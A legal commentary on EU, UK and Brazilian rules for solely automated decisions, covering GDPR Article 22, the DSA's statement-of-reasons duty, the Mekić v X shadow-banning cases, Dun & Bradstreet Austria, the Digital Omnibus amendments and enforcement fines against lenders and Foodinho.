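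Mekić brought two cases. In the first, he asked for his personal data and for information about the automated decision to restrict his account. X replied that there was no automated decision because humans had chosen the settings of the detection system. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected this argument on 4 July, holding that it did not matter who had built the system because no human had taken part in the decision.

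The court then applied the Working Party's factors and found a significant effect on two grounds. Mekić used the account to present himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. The court also considered that a link to child abuse might have led X to report him to NCMEC, an American organisation that works against such abuse. He might then have faced a criminal complaint in the United States and been unable to enter the country.

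The first ground is convincing, though it would not help a user who posts only for friends. The second is more doubtful. In the same ruling, the court found too little evidence that X had reported him, since X firmly denied it and he could point only to a later post by Elon Musk. The two findings are compatible because the Working Party's test concerns a decision's potential effects. But if a remote possibility of being reported is enough, almost anyone whom software wrongly links to a serious crime could meet the threshold, even after a five-day restriction. That may be the right result, given how damaging the suspicion is.

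The court accepted that X may restrict an account while it investigates, and it objected to X keeping the account holder uninformed, not to the restriction itself. It ordered X to give him his data and an explanation of the automated decision within a month, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. X also had to disclose its reputation scores and labels for him, and the entries about him in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on an account. The court did not order X to disclose anything about a blacklist, because he had not shown that he was on one.

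X released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. After reading the full notes, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X on 14 April 2026 to disclose most of them, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The court allowed X to withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which might help people who run bots.

Mekić brought the second case, under the DSA, through the European procedure for small claims. Another judge at the Amsterdam District Court (2024) decided it on 5 July. X argued that Article 17 did not apply because the article mentions the visibility of "specific" information, and X had restricted an account. The judge held that hiding the whole account also hides its posts, so X owed Mekić a statement of reasons. The judge found that none of X's messages met the requirements for one, and rejected the argument that X handles too many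 posts to explain every restriction, because the DSA places additional duties on large platforms.

The judge didn't need to consider Mekić's career or American border officials, because Article 17 of the DSA lists visibility restrictions. This test was easier to meet, but it did not get Mekić a better remedy. The judge found a breach of Article 17 but neither formally declared it nor ordered X to provide a new statement of reasons. By then Mekić knew why X had restricted him, had claimed no damage from the missing explanation, and had already gone to court.

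The judge did award him $1.87 for breach of contract, the part of his subscription fee that covered the restricted days, after finding that X's terms were unfair to consumers. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls this the first award of damages under the DSA, but the judgment doesn't support that description. X also had to give him a proper point of contact, which Article 12 of the DSA requires, or pay up to €100,000 in penalties.

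Neither judge discussed what the finding on the contract means under the GDPR. If hiding an account deprives a paying user of a service they are owed under the contract, it arguably also has a legal effect, and the user would not need to prove anything about their profession.

A Belgian member of the European Parliament won a comparable case against Meta in the Ghent Court of Appeal. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that the court considered the shadow ban significant under Article 22, but not the removal of several posts. Removal is harsher for any single post, but a shadow ban reduces the audience for everything a politician publishes, and the politician may not notice it. The DSA's list includes both measures.

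### The Data Protection Board on automated moderation

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, adopted draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, which were open for comments until 31 October of that year. According to Reed Smith's *Bridging frameworks*, the guidelines start from the principle that the DSA does not override the GDPR or lower its level of protection. A platform that sends a statement of reasons that meets every DSA requirement may therefore still violate Article 22 of the GDPR.

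In its guidelines, the EDPB is most cautious about moderation that platforms undertake on their own initiative, as X did when it scanned Mekić's post. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025), the EDPB suggests that platforms should generally rely on their "legitimate interests" to justify such searches, take precautions to ensure accuracy, and avoid automated decisions with legal effects. The last recommendation makes sense because legitimate interests can justify ordinary processing of personal data but are not among the three situations in which Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision with a significant effect.

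The EDPB also drew attention to the error rates of machine-learning tools. EDRi (2025) welcomed this because of the risks when platforms use these tools at scale. If software restricts a million posts a day and is wrong in 1% of cases, it wrongly restricts 10,000 posts a day. Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025) notes that the guidelines repeat the DSA's requirement that staff review complaints.

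A platform could follow this advice by letting software demote individual posts and having employees check account closures before they take effect. But it would need to know which users depend on their accounts, and Mekić's case suggests that software is bad at identifying them.

### Decisions that the laws leave out

The GDPR and the LGPD apply only to personal data. Suppose a taxi app raises its prices for everyone in a district because demand is high. Neither law covers the increase, even if it hurts a particular passenger badly, since the app has not used any information about her. A limited company refused a loan by a bank's software has no claim of its own under Article 22, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The DSA also protects companies, so a company whose page disappears from a social network can demand reasons just as an individual can.

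Policing and security are mostly outside both data protection laws. When police or prosecutors process data to prevent or prosecute crime, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. That directive also restricts solely automated decisions and, where national law permits them, requires a right to human intervention. National security is outside EU law altogether. Article 4 of the LGPD excludes processing exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation, and leaves these areas to separate legislation. Looking for signs of crime does not by itself exempt a private company from the GDPR, as X's case shows.

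Under the DSA, a small marketplace that closes someone's account must explain why, but it is usually exempt from running a complaint system, so it may not have to reconsider the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exemption, so a trader who makes her living from sales on the marketplace could demand human intervention if software alone closed her account.

Providers also do not have to give a statement of reasons for removing deceptive high-volume commercial content, chiefly spam. Husovec considers this exception rather narrow because war propaganda spread by bots, for instance, is deceptive and plentiful but usually not commercial. An honest user whom software mistakes for a spammer, such as a small shop, is entitled to reasons, but the provider will not send any as long as it accepts the software's classification. Users also receive no reasons if the provider has no electronic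 contact details for them. If volunteers moderate a forum independently of the company that hosts it, as on parts of Reddit, Husovec thinks they may not have to give reasons.

### Six decisions under the three laws

The table shows which provisions apply if software alone made each decision using the person's data and none of these exclusions is relevant. Driver deactivation is not in the DSA column because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber, which closely controlled the rides, provided a transport service, not just an online one. The LGPD column follows the plain wording of Article 20.

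| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | LGPD Article 20 | DSA Article 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | Yes; recital 71 names it | Yes; it affects the applicant's interests, and credit profiles are on the list | No |
| Job rejection | Yes; recital 71 names online recruitment | Yes; professional profiles are on the list | No |
| Driver deactivation | Yes; the driver loses income and usually a contract | Yes; it affects the driver's interests | Normally no, for a transport service like Uber's |
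| Post removed | Depends on the consequences; the Ghent court did not find the removal of several posts significant | Probably; the author has an interest in publishing | Yes, if the reason is illegality or breach of terms |
| Post demoted | Uncertain for a single post; more likely if the platform hides a whole account that someone uses for work | Probably, if the author can show a loss of reach | Yes, if the platform targets specific content for illegality or breach of terms; no for general ranking changes |
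| Targeted advert | Usually no; possible if it exploits a known weakness | Arguable, because consumer profiles are on the list | No for the person who sees it; yes for an advertiser whose advert the platform removes as illegal or against its terms |

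## When full automation is allowed

Article 22(2) of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision with a significant effect if it rests on a contract, a law or explicit consent. In all other cases, whether the decision is allowed depends on the meaning of "the right not to be subject to" such a decision. Some lawyers read these words as a ban that binds every controller from the start. Others read them as a right that people must invoke, like the right to refuse marketing mail, which a company may send until the recipient tells it to stop.

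### A ban or a right to object

Suppose a lender's software refuses 20,000 applicants a year, 150 of them object, and none of the three exceptions applies. Under a ban, all 20,000 refusals are unlawful, and the data protection authority can fine the lender without waiting for a complaint. Under a right to object, the lender has to reconsider 150 cases, and the other 19,850 refusals stand, mostly because the applicants didn't know they could object.

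There are good textual arguments both for reading Article 22 as a right that people must invoke and for reading it as a ban. The article uses the word "right" and comes directly after the right to object, in the chapter on data subjects' rights. Lawmakers could also have worded it as a ban, since the directive on police data, which the EU adopted on the same day as the GDPR, requires member states to prohibit comparable decisions. But the exception for explicit consent makes little sense if people have to object first, because no company would need to ask for consent if silence were enough to permit full automation.

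In its guidelines, the Working Party interpreted Article 22(1) as a ban on fully automated decisions because a ban also protects people who take no action. The CJEU settled the question the same way in the SCHUFA judgment, although the Wiesbaden court had not asked about it. The CJEU explained briefly that Article 22(2) and recital 71 authorise such decisions only in the listed cases. A lender must therefore know which exception it relies on before it automates its decisions, and must be able to prove that the exception applies.

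### Necessary for a contract

Under the contract exception, the controller has to show that it needs full automation to enter into or perform a contract. The Working Party considers full automation unnecessary if another effective method would intrude less on the person's privacy.

The guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. Its staff can't read them all, so it may use software to remove the irrelevant ones and draw up a shortlist. An employer with 60 applications can't justify automation this way. Cases in between are harder, partly because the answer depends on how many staff the controller has chosen to employ. A bank that closes its loan department should not be able to argue that it has nobody left to read applications, but an online lender that never had such a department might well make that argument.

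The CJEU has interpreted similar wording in Article 6 of the GDPR strictly. That article allows ordinary processing that is necessary for a contract, and in a 2023 case about Facebook the court held that such processing must be objectively indispensable for a purpose integral to the contract. If the court applied the same standard to Article 22, many instant loan decisions would probably not meet it, because banks have long made loans without them.

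Credit agencies have a further problem when their score counts as a decision, because the applicant has no contract with the agency, only a prospective one with the bank. Article 22(2) refers to a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", not "the" controller, so an agency can argue that the bank's contract qualifies. It would still have to show that the contract depended on a fully automated score.

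### Authorised by law

The next exception applies where EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. The law must permit this kind of automated decision, not just give an authority the task for which it uses the software.

Germany's tax code, for example, has since 2017 allowed tax offices to assess income tax returns entirely by software, unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a designated field of the return that something needs individual attention. They can therefore get human review before the decision, which is more than Article 22 itself requires. Germany's new section on credit scoring, which lists data that may not be used and gives a right to a human decision, also belongs under this exception.

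The weakness of this exception is that the legislature writes both the permission and the safeguards. A government can pass a law allowing automated benefit decisions, and Article 22 doesn't expressly require that law to give claimants access to a human. Claimants may then have weaker rights against the state than a bank's customers have against the bank. Such a law must still respect the GDPR's principles and include suitable safeguards.

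### Explicit consent

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely and for a specific purpose, know what they are agreeing to, and can withdraw it. For full automation, it must also be explicit. Ticking a box beside a sentence about the automated decision can be enough, but continuing to use a website is not.

A practical test of whether consent is free is what happens to someone who refuses. Suppose a bank lets every applicant choose between a decision by software within a minute and one by an employee within two days, on the same terms. Someone who picks the software has consented freely. If the bank tells applicants to accept the software or go elsewhere, their consent is doubtful, and if every bank does the same, their consent means very little. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because a job applicant cannot realistically refuse.

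A controller that can meet this test already has staff who can make the decision. So the exception is useful mainly to organisations that want to offer automation as an extra, rather than to those that want to replace their staff with it.

### Sensitive data

Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for what the GDPR calls special categories of data. These include data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to their use, or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Either way, the controller needs suitable safeguards.

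A life insurer whose software reads applicants' medical histories and sets their premiums needs explicit consent to use the health data, even if it can show that full automation is necessary for the contract. For that consent to be free, applicants who refuse must be able to have an employee assess their application instead.

The rule becomes much harder to apply when software infers sensitive facts from ordinary data. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, which a public body had to publish online, the CJEU held that the name of an official's partner can be sensitive data because it can indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a card payment to a fertility clinic or a donation to a mosque is sensitive data in a lender's files. A lender whose model uses full payment histories can hardly avoid such entries, so it should filter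 them out or obtain explicit consent.

Recital 71 adds that solely automated decisions with a significant effect should not concern children. Article 22 contains no such rule, and the Working Party did not treat the recital as an absolute ban.

### Automating first and reviewing later

Brazil's LGPD has no counterpart to the ban in Article 22(1) of the GDPR. A Brazilian lender needs a legal basis for using personal data, and the protection of credit is one of the ten that the law lists. The lender doesn't need a further justification for leaving the decision to software. The applicant can request a review after the decision, though not necessarily by a human. In the example, all 20,000 refusals would be lawful in this respect, and the lender would owe a review to the 150 people who asked.

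The DSA also allows platforms to automate their first decision. This is easier to defend for content than for credit, since a large platform receives far more posts than people could check, and illegal material would stay online until someone reviewed it. The DSA requires providers to report publicly how they use automation in moderation and how accurate it is. It requires platforms to involve qualified staff only when a user complains.

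The GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions also applies to platforms in the EU. If software alone closes the account of someone who earns a living from it, the platform needs one of the three exceptions, most plausibly that the decision is necessary for its contract with the user. Because a platform handles so many decisions, it has a stronger case than a regional bank that automation is necessary, at least for the first decision. The case is weaker for closing long-standing accounts, because such closures are less frequent and could usually wait for an employee.

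### The Commission's proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new version of GDPR Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that a decision with a significant effect "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three existing situations. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

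Replacing the right with a permission would matter less than it seems. A rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions hold is a ban with exceptions, and the CJEU already reads Article 22 that way. Companies would still need one of the exceptions, though people would lose a right they can name in a complaint.

The new necessity test would change much more. Under the Working Party's test, a lender has to compare its software with every other effective way of making the decision, including a loan officer. Recital 38 of the proposal would limit this comparison to automated methods. The lender should choose the least intrusive of those that are equally effective, but the fact that a human could decide would no longer count against automation. The lender would then mainly have to show that it needs to assess applicants before lending to them, which is true of every lender.

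The Commission's reason was legal certainty. It also maintained that the package as a whole would preserve the same standards of protection, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate. The first point has some force, because "necessary" is vague and two careful lawyers could easily disagree about how it applies to an employer with 2,000 applications. A refused applicant could still ask for human intervention under Article 22(3). But that safeguard only helps people who ask, whereas the present test requires some organisations to have a human decide every case.

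The proposal, which was intended to create certainty, also had a drafting flaw. It merged the first two paragraphs of Article 22 into one but left the third unchanged, so the third paragraph's duty to offer human intervention would have referred to exceptions in a paragraph that no longer existed. A court would surely have understood what was meant.

Eleven national business federations, including those of Germany, France and Italy, supported the change in a *Joint Business Statement* (2026), published in June by SPCR, the group's Czech member. They wanted to replace the "right not to be subject" with three explicit legal bases, and to leave unchanged the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. They argued that legal ambiguity undermines both compliance and innovation as companies make more decisions with AI, and that the new wording would fit better with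 the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. But the AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, which include software for credit scoring and recruitment, so consistency with it is hardly a reason to care less about whether a human could make the decision.

EDRi (2026) objected in February that the changes to the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. It later warned that the Council's draft could make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions wherever a contract was involved, and it urged governments not to reopen the article at all. The Commission's wording would have overruled the necessity test that data protection authorities had set out in their guidelines long before the proposal.

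### What the Council did with it

The Council struck out the amendment and recital 38 in February 2026, to EDRi's relief. On 17 April the Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's work for six months, reintroduced them in modified form at the request of several governments. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes the new version as a compromise. The compromise leaves the "right not to be subject" and the three exceptions in Article 22 unchanged. It moves the looser test of necessity into recital 38, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it.

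The draft mandate of 22 June takes the same approach. Its Article 22 again begins with the right, and recital 38 adds that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also make. It also corrects the cross-reference to the safeguards and repeats the rule on sensitive data.

The Council's version could loosen the test nearly as much as the Commission's, even though it leaves Article 22 almost unchanged. A recital cannot override an article, so a judge could in theory continue to apply the strict test. But Article 22 doesn't define "necessary", so recital 38 doesn't contradict it. A court trying to determine what the lawmakers meant would probably follow the recital, and the data protection authorities would have to revise their guidelines.

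The business federations called the June text unacceptable, mainly because of omissions in other parts of it. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that Germany and seven other member states then asked for more time, and that the Council took the item off its agenda. AAVIT, a Czech technology association, had campaigned for the postponement.

The Council agreed its mandate on 21 October 2026. White describes its provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but doesn't mention automated decisions. The June wording is therefore a reasonable guide to the Council's position on Article 22, though the October text may differ.

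The European Parliament is further behind. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier draft. But the draft is not yet the Parliament's position, and Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Parliament still had no position on 25 October. Negotiations can't begin until it has one. In March, the heads of state and government called for agreement on all pending packages of this kind before the end of 2026, which now looks very ambitious.

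### The United Kingdom drops the general ban

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as national law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, which have applied since February 2026. The Commission proposed widening one of the three exceptions to Article 22's ban, but the UK went much further, abolishing the ban for most decisions and keeping it only for particular kinds of data and processing.

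Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The article defines a "significant decision" as one with a legal or similarly significant effect, as in the EU.

Article 22B sets out the remaining restrictions. Software alone may make a significant decision based even partly on sensitive data only if the person has given explicit consent, or if the decision is both necessary for a contract or grounded in law and there is a substantial public interest in using the data. Controllers also may not fully automate significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new category of purposes, such as preventing crime, for which the Act does not require them to weigh their interests against the individual's. For all other significant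 decisions, an ordinary legal basis is enough. A British employer with 60 applications can therefore rely on its own legitimate interests to let software reject 55 of them, whereas a German employer would have to show that it needed the software to do so.

Under Article 22C, whenever software alone makes a significant decision about someone, the controller must inform them of it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In one respect this is better than Article 22 of the GDPR, because these safeguards also apply to decisions that a law authorises. A British benefit claimant therefore has a statutory minimum of protection, whereas the GDPR leaves the safeguards for such decisions to each member state's legislature.

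Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. They can also add detail to the safeguards.

Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group opposed the reform because it leaves individuals to notice and challenge bad decisions. For most decisions, the UK has in effect chosen the model that the CJEU rejected in SCHUFA. The lender with 20,000 refusals could rely on its legitimate interests, provided that it used no sensitive data, and would have to provide human intervention only for the 150 people who asked for it. The duty to inform people about each decision answers part of the campaigners' criticism, because people must know that software made a decision before they can contest it on that basis, but it doesn't help applicants who lack the time or confidence to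 argue with a bank.

The ministers' powers are a more serious weakness, because a regulation could declare that some kinds of quick sign-off count as meaningful human involvement. Decisions made that way would no longer count as solely automated, and people would lose all the safeguards in Article 22C. A minister could also use the power to rule out such sign-offs, which would give British applicants more certainty than the EU's case-by-case approach.

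The EU has so far accepted the reform. In December 2025 the Commission renewed the decisions that let personal data flow freely to the UK, which required it to find that British law offers essentially equivalent protection. The Commission had proposed relaxing the EU's own rule a month earlier.

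## How a person gets an explanation and human intervention under the GDPR

A woman applies on her bank's website for a credit card with a €3,000 limit, and software refuses her within seconds. The main reason is an unpaid €640 phone bill that a credit agency has attached to her file. The bill belongs to the previous tenant of her flat. She has never heard of it, and the refusal doesn't mention it. If the bank may automate the decision because it is necessary for the contract, Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles her to human intervention, but she can't make good use of that right until she finds out about the phone bill.

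| Step | GDPR article | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The bank tells her that it automates decisions | 13(2)(f); 14(2)(g) for data from other sources | When it collects data from her; normally within a month for data from others |
| She asks for her data and an explanation | 15(1), including 15(1)(h) | The bank has one month to answer, and up to two more if the request is complex |
| She asks for human intervention, gives her own account and contests the refusal | 22(3) | The same, because Article 12(3) covers all these requests |
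| An employee makes a new decision | 22(3) | No separate limit |
| She complains to the data protection authority | 77 | If the authority neither handles the complaint nor reports on it within three months, she can sue the authority under Article 78 |
| She sues the bank | 79; 82 for damages | National limitation periods |

### Notice and the access request

Article 13 requires the bank to give the applicant a notice when she fills in the form, containing "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the envisaged consequences for her. Most applicants will see this notice as a paragraph in a privacy policy, before they have a refusal to ask about. JD Supra reported that the Finnish data protection authority once ordered a credit company to rewrite its notice within 30 days so that borrowers could understand the reasons for a decision.

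The GDPR doesn't expressly require the bank to repeat any of this when it refuses her. In its guidelines, the Working Party only recommended, as good practice, that the message delivering the decision link to an appeals process and give a timescale and a named contact.

For consumer credit, newer rules fill this gap. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which lenders have had to follow since 20 November 2026, requires them to tell refused applicants that they used automated processing and how to obtain a human assessment. These rules apply when the credit check *involves* automated processing, so they still apply if a clerk confirms the result. Applicants also have a right to an explanation. Because the directive's wording is so similar to the GDPR's, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to what that explanation must contain,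 but notes that not everyone agrees.

The access request is free, and the applicant needn't give a reason for it. She should ask for a copy of her data as well as the explanation, so that she can see both that the phone bill is in her file and that it affected the decision. If the bank decides not to act on her request, it must tell her within a month why not and that she can complain.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would let controllers reject access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Liberties, a civil liberties group, objects that the changes to Article 12 would make it harder for people to get their data. An applicant looking for a mistake in her credit file is using the right as intended, but a bank that expects a lawsuit might consider her request abusive.

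### The dispute over a right to explanation

For years lawyers disagreed about whether an applicant refused by a bank's software could demand the reasons for that decision, or only a general description of how the software works. Article 22(3) doesn't mention an explanation; only the non-binding recital 71 does.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi made the best-known case against a right to explanation in 2017. The European Parliament had proposed requiring an explanation in the article itself, but the final text mentions it only in the recital, which looks like a deliberate choice. They also pointed out that Articles 13, 14 and 15 use the same words about "the logic involved". A notice under Article 13 comes before any decision, so it can only describe the system in general. They concluded that the same words in Article 15 require no more than a general description.

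One reply is that people can make an access request after the decision, when there is a result to explain. Another relies on the right to contest the decision. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation as a seeming prerequisite for contesting an automated decision. For example, if the credit-card applicant has to guess the reason for the decision, she'll probably send the bank her payslips, which don't address the phone bill.

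I think the textual argument against a right to an explanation is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, but without an explanation, people can hardly use their right to contest an automated decision.

### What the court decided in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

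An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had to give CK more information. The agency sent nothing further, and the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court. An expert the court appointed thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought she should receive a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

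The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. Its main reason was that people cannot fully use their right to contest a decision unless they understand why it went against them. The court based the right to an explanation on Article 15, which is binding, and cited recital 71 only in support, so it avoided the objection that recitals are not binding. It did not separately address the argument about the timing of notices.

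The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A general leaflet on credit scoring is not enough, because the person must be able to tell which of her data the software used. The court added that complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. A bank therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it is unable to explain its model, and that inability calls its use of the model into question.

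Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete formula with 40 weights could still leave an applicant unaware that a phone bill led to her rejection. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

That suggestion is useful, but the bank can choose which change to describe. Suppose applicants need 600 points and she got 560. The unpaid phone bill took 70 points off her score, and every extra €100 of monthly income would have added 5. The bank could truthfully write that she would have got the card without the unpaid bill, or with €800 more income a month. Only the first explanation leads her to the mistake. The bank can't rely on the second alone, because it must also identify the data it used.

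State and colleagues showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a credit decision, including some that compared the applicant with similar cases that had a different outcome. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The study used only nine questionnaires and six interviews, so it gives reason for caution about off-the-shelf tools but is too small to measure how well they work.

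### Trade secrets

The bank may reply that the weight it gives an unpaid bill is a trade secret. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it must then give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU had held in *SCHUFA* that national law can't decide the result of such weighing in advance, and it applied that rule to reject an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores would.

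This is a sensible compromise, since a rival lender could otherwise collect the model's weights by sending access requests. But the applicant often has to trust someone else to check whether the explanation is true. The process is also slow. CK's case concerned a phone contract worth €120 a year, yet more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

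Courts can be quite precise when they do this weighing, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was with X's internal log.

### What counts as human intervention

Once the applicant knows about the phone bill, she can ask for human intervention. She should ask when she contests the refusal, in the same message, and attach her tenancy agreement to show that she moved in after the bill was due. Kaminski, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), calls this part of the GDPR a version of "algorithmic due process", because it gives people an opportunity to be heard.

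Article 22(3) refers to intervention "on the part of the controller", so the bank supplies the reviewer and the applicant cannot insist on an outsider. As in the test for meaningful involvement, the reviewer must be able to change the result, so a call-centre employee who can only pass on the applicant's message or run the same software again doesn't qualify. The bank could probably use a contractor who has the power to grant the card. The Working Party's guidelines also say that the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added.

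In this case, the reviewer should therefore see the application, the agency's entry, the tenancy agreement and the reasons for the low score, which the reviewer needs as much as the applicant does. The score alone would be useless, because a score of 560 does not show whether the phone bill is hers.

It is less clear whether the reviewer must decide the whole application afresh. The reviewer must do more than confirm that the software ran as designed, since it did and the refusal was still wrong. That could mean examining only the point she raised. The Working Party goes further and demands a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, which comes close to a fresh decision. Neither Article 22(3) nor the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* settles the question.

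The reviewer's fresh decision can be the same as the original. The reviewer may consider the score and apply the bank's usual lending criteria, and the GDPR gives nobody a right to credit. If the reviewer disregards the phone bill but still refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low, the applicant has received the human intervention she was entitled to.

The new refusal is a human decision, so Article 22 no longer applies and she can't demand another review under it. It is also debatable whether the bank must explain the new refusal. Recital 71 refers to an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment", which could well include the outcome of the human review, but the CJEU has tied the binding right of explanation to automated decisions.

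The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has done the most visible work on how to organise human involvement. It released a practical guide in July 2025, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of the consultation that preceded the guide, shows how unsettled the subject was. Respondents wanted clearer definitions and practical examples, several asked what legal status the guide would have, and a few asked about intervention after a solely automated decision, which is the applicant's situation. The guide is not law, but it carries some weight because the AP cited it when asking the Dutch Tax Administration for a plan on its automated selection of cases for checks.

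Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance, but the GDPR does not list the records that would prove a proper review. A bank without any records would struggle to show that it complied. A useful file would show when she asked, who reviewed the case and with what permissions, which documents that person opened, how they dealt with the tenancy agreement, and why they decided as they did. Uber lost in Amsterdam largely because it could not show such things about its staff. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested that an organisation's data protection officer, who monitors compliance internally, could help supervise reviews.

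### When the bank doesn't answer

If the bank ignores her or sends a stock reply, she can complain to the authority, sue, or both. The authority can order the bank to comply and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A court can order an explanation and award damages.

Two German authorities have fined banks or finance companies over cases almost identical to hers. In May 2023 the Berlin authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. Software had rejected a customer's credit-card application despite a good credit history and a high income, and the customer asked for the reasons. The authority cited Article 22(3) and the access right in Article 15(1)(h). IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp: "Those affected must be able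 to understand the automated decision."

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). A finance company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, then failed to explain the refusals adequately when they asked for reasons. The blog datenschutz notizen describes the replies as boilerplate. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked hard to improve its procedure, and the company accepted it. Both fines were for poor explanations, and it is unclear from either case whether the customers eventually got their cards.

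The Italian authority went further against Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, fining it €2.6 million in June 2021. Wikilabour (2021), an Italian labour law site, reports that Foodinho had not properly informed its riders about how its system worked and had no guarantee that the algorithms rating them were accurate. The authority also ordered the company to introduce measures to protect riders against automated decisions.

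Three years later the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million, in its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024). The inquiry began after the company deactivated a rider's account following a fatal road accident in 2022, according to ID Tech Wire. Eurofound (2024), an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the violations affected more than 35,000 couriers and that the company sent standardised messages when it blocked or deactivated accounts.

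Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists Article 22(3) among more than a dozen provisions cited in the 2024 decision. Others concerned matters such as location tracking and facial recognition, so the €5 million fine was not for missing human review alone. It amounts to less than €143 per courier, and none of it went to the couriers. The authority had to act against the company a second time, which suggests that the first fine and order did not do enough.

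### What the AI Act adds

If a clerk had confirmed the refusal after a brief but real review of the application, Article 22 would not apply to the bank's decision, and the applicant would lose the GDPR rights to an explanation and human intervention. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for cases like this.

The right to an explanation under the EU AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, the decision significantly affects a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit scoring but not fraud detection. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

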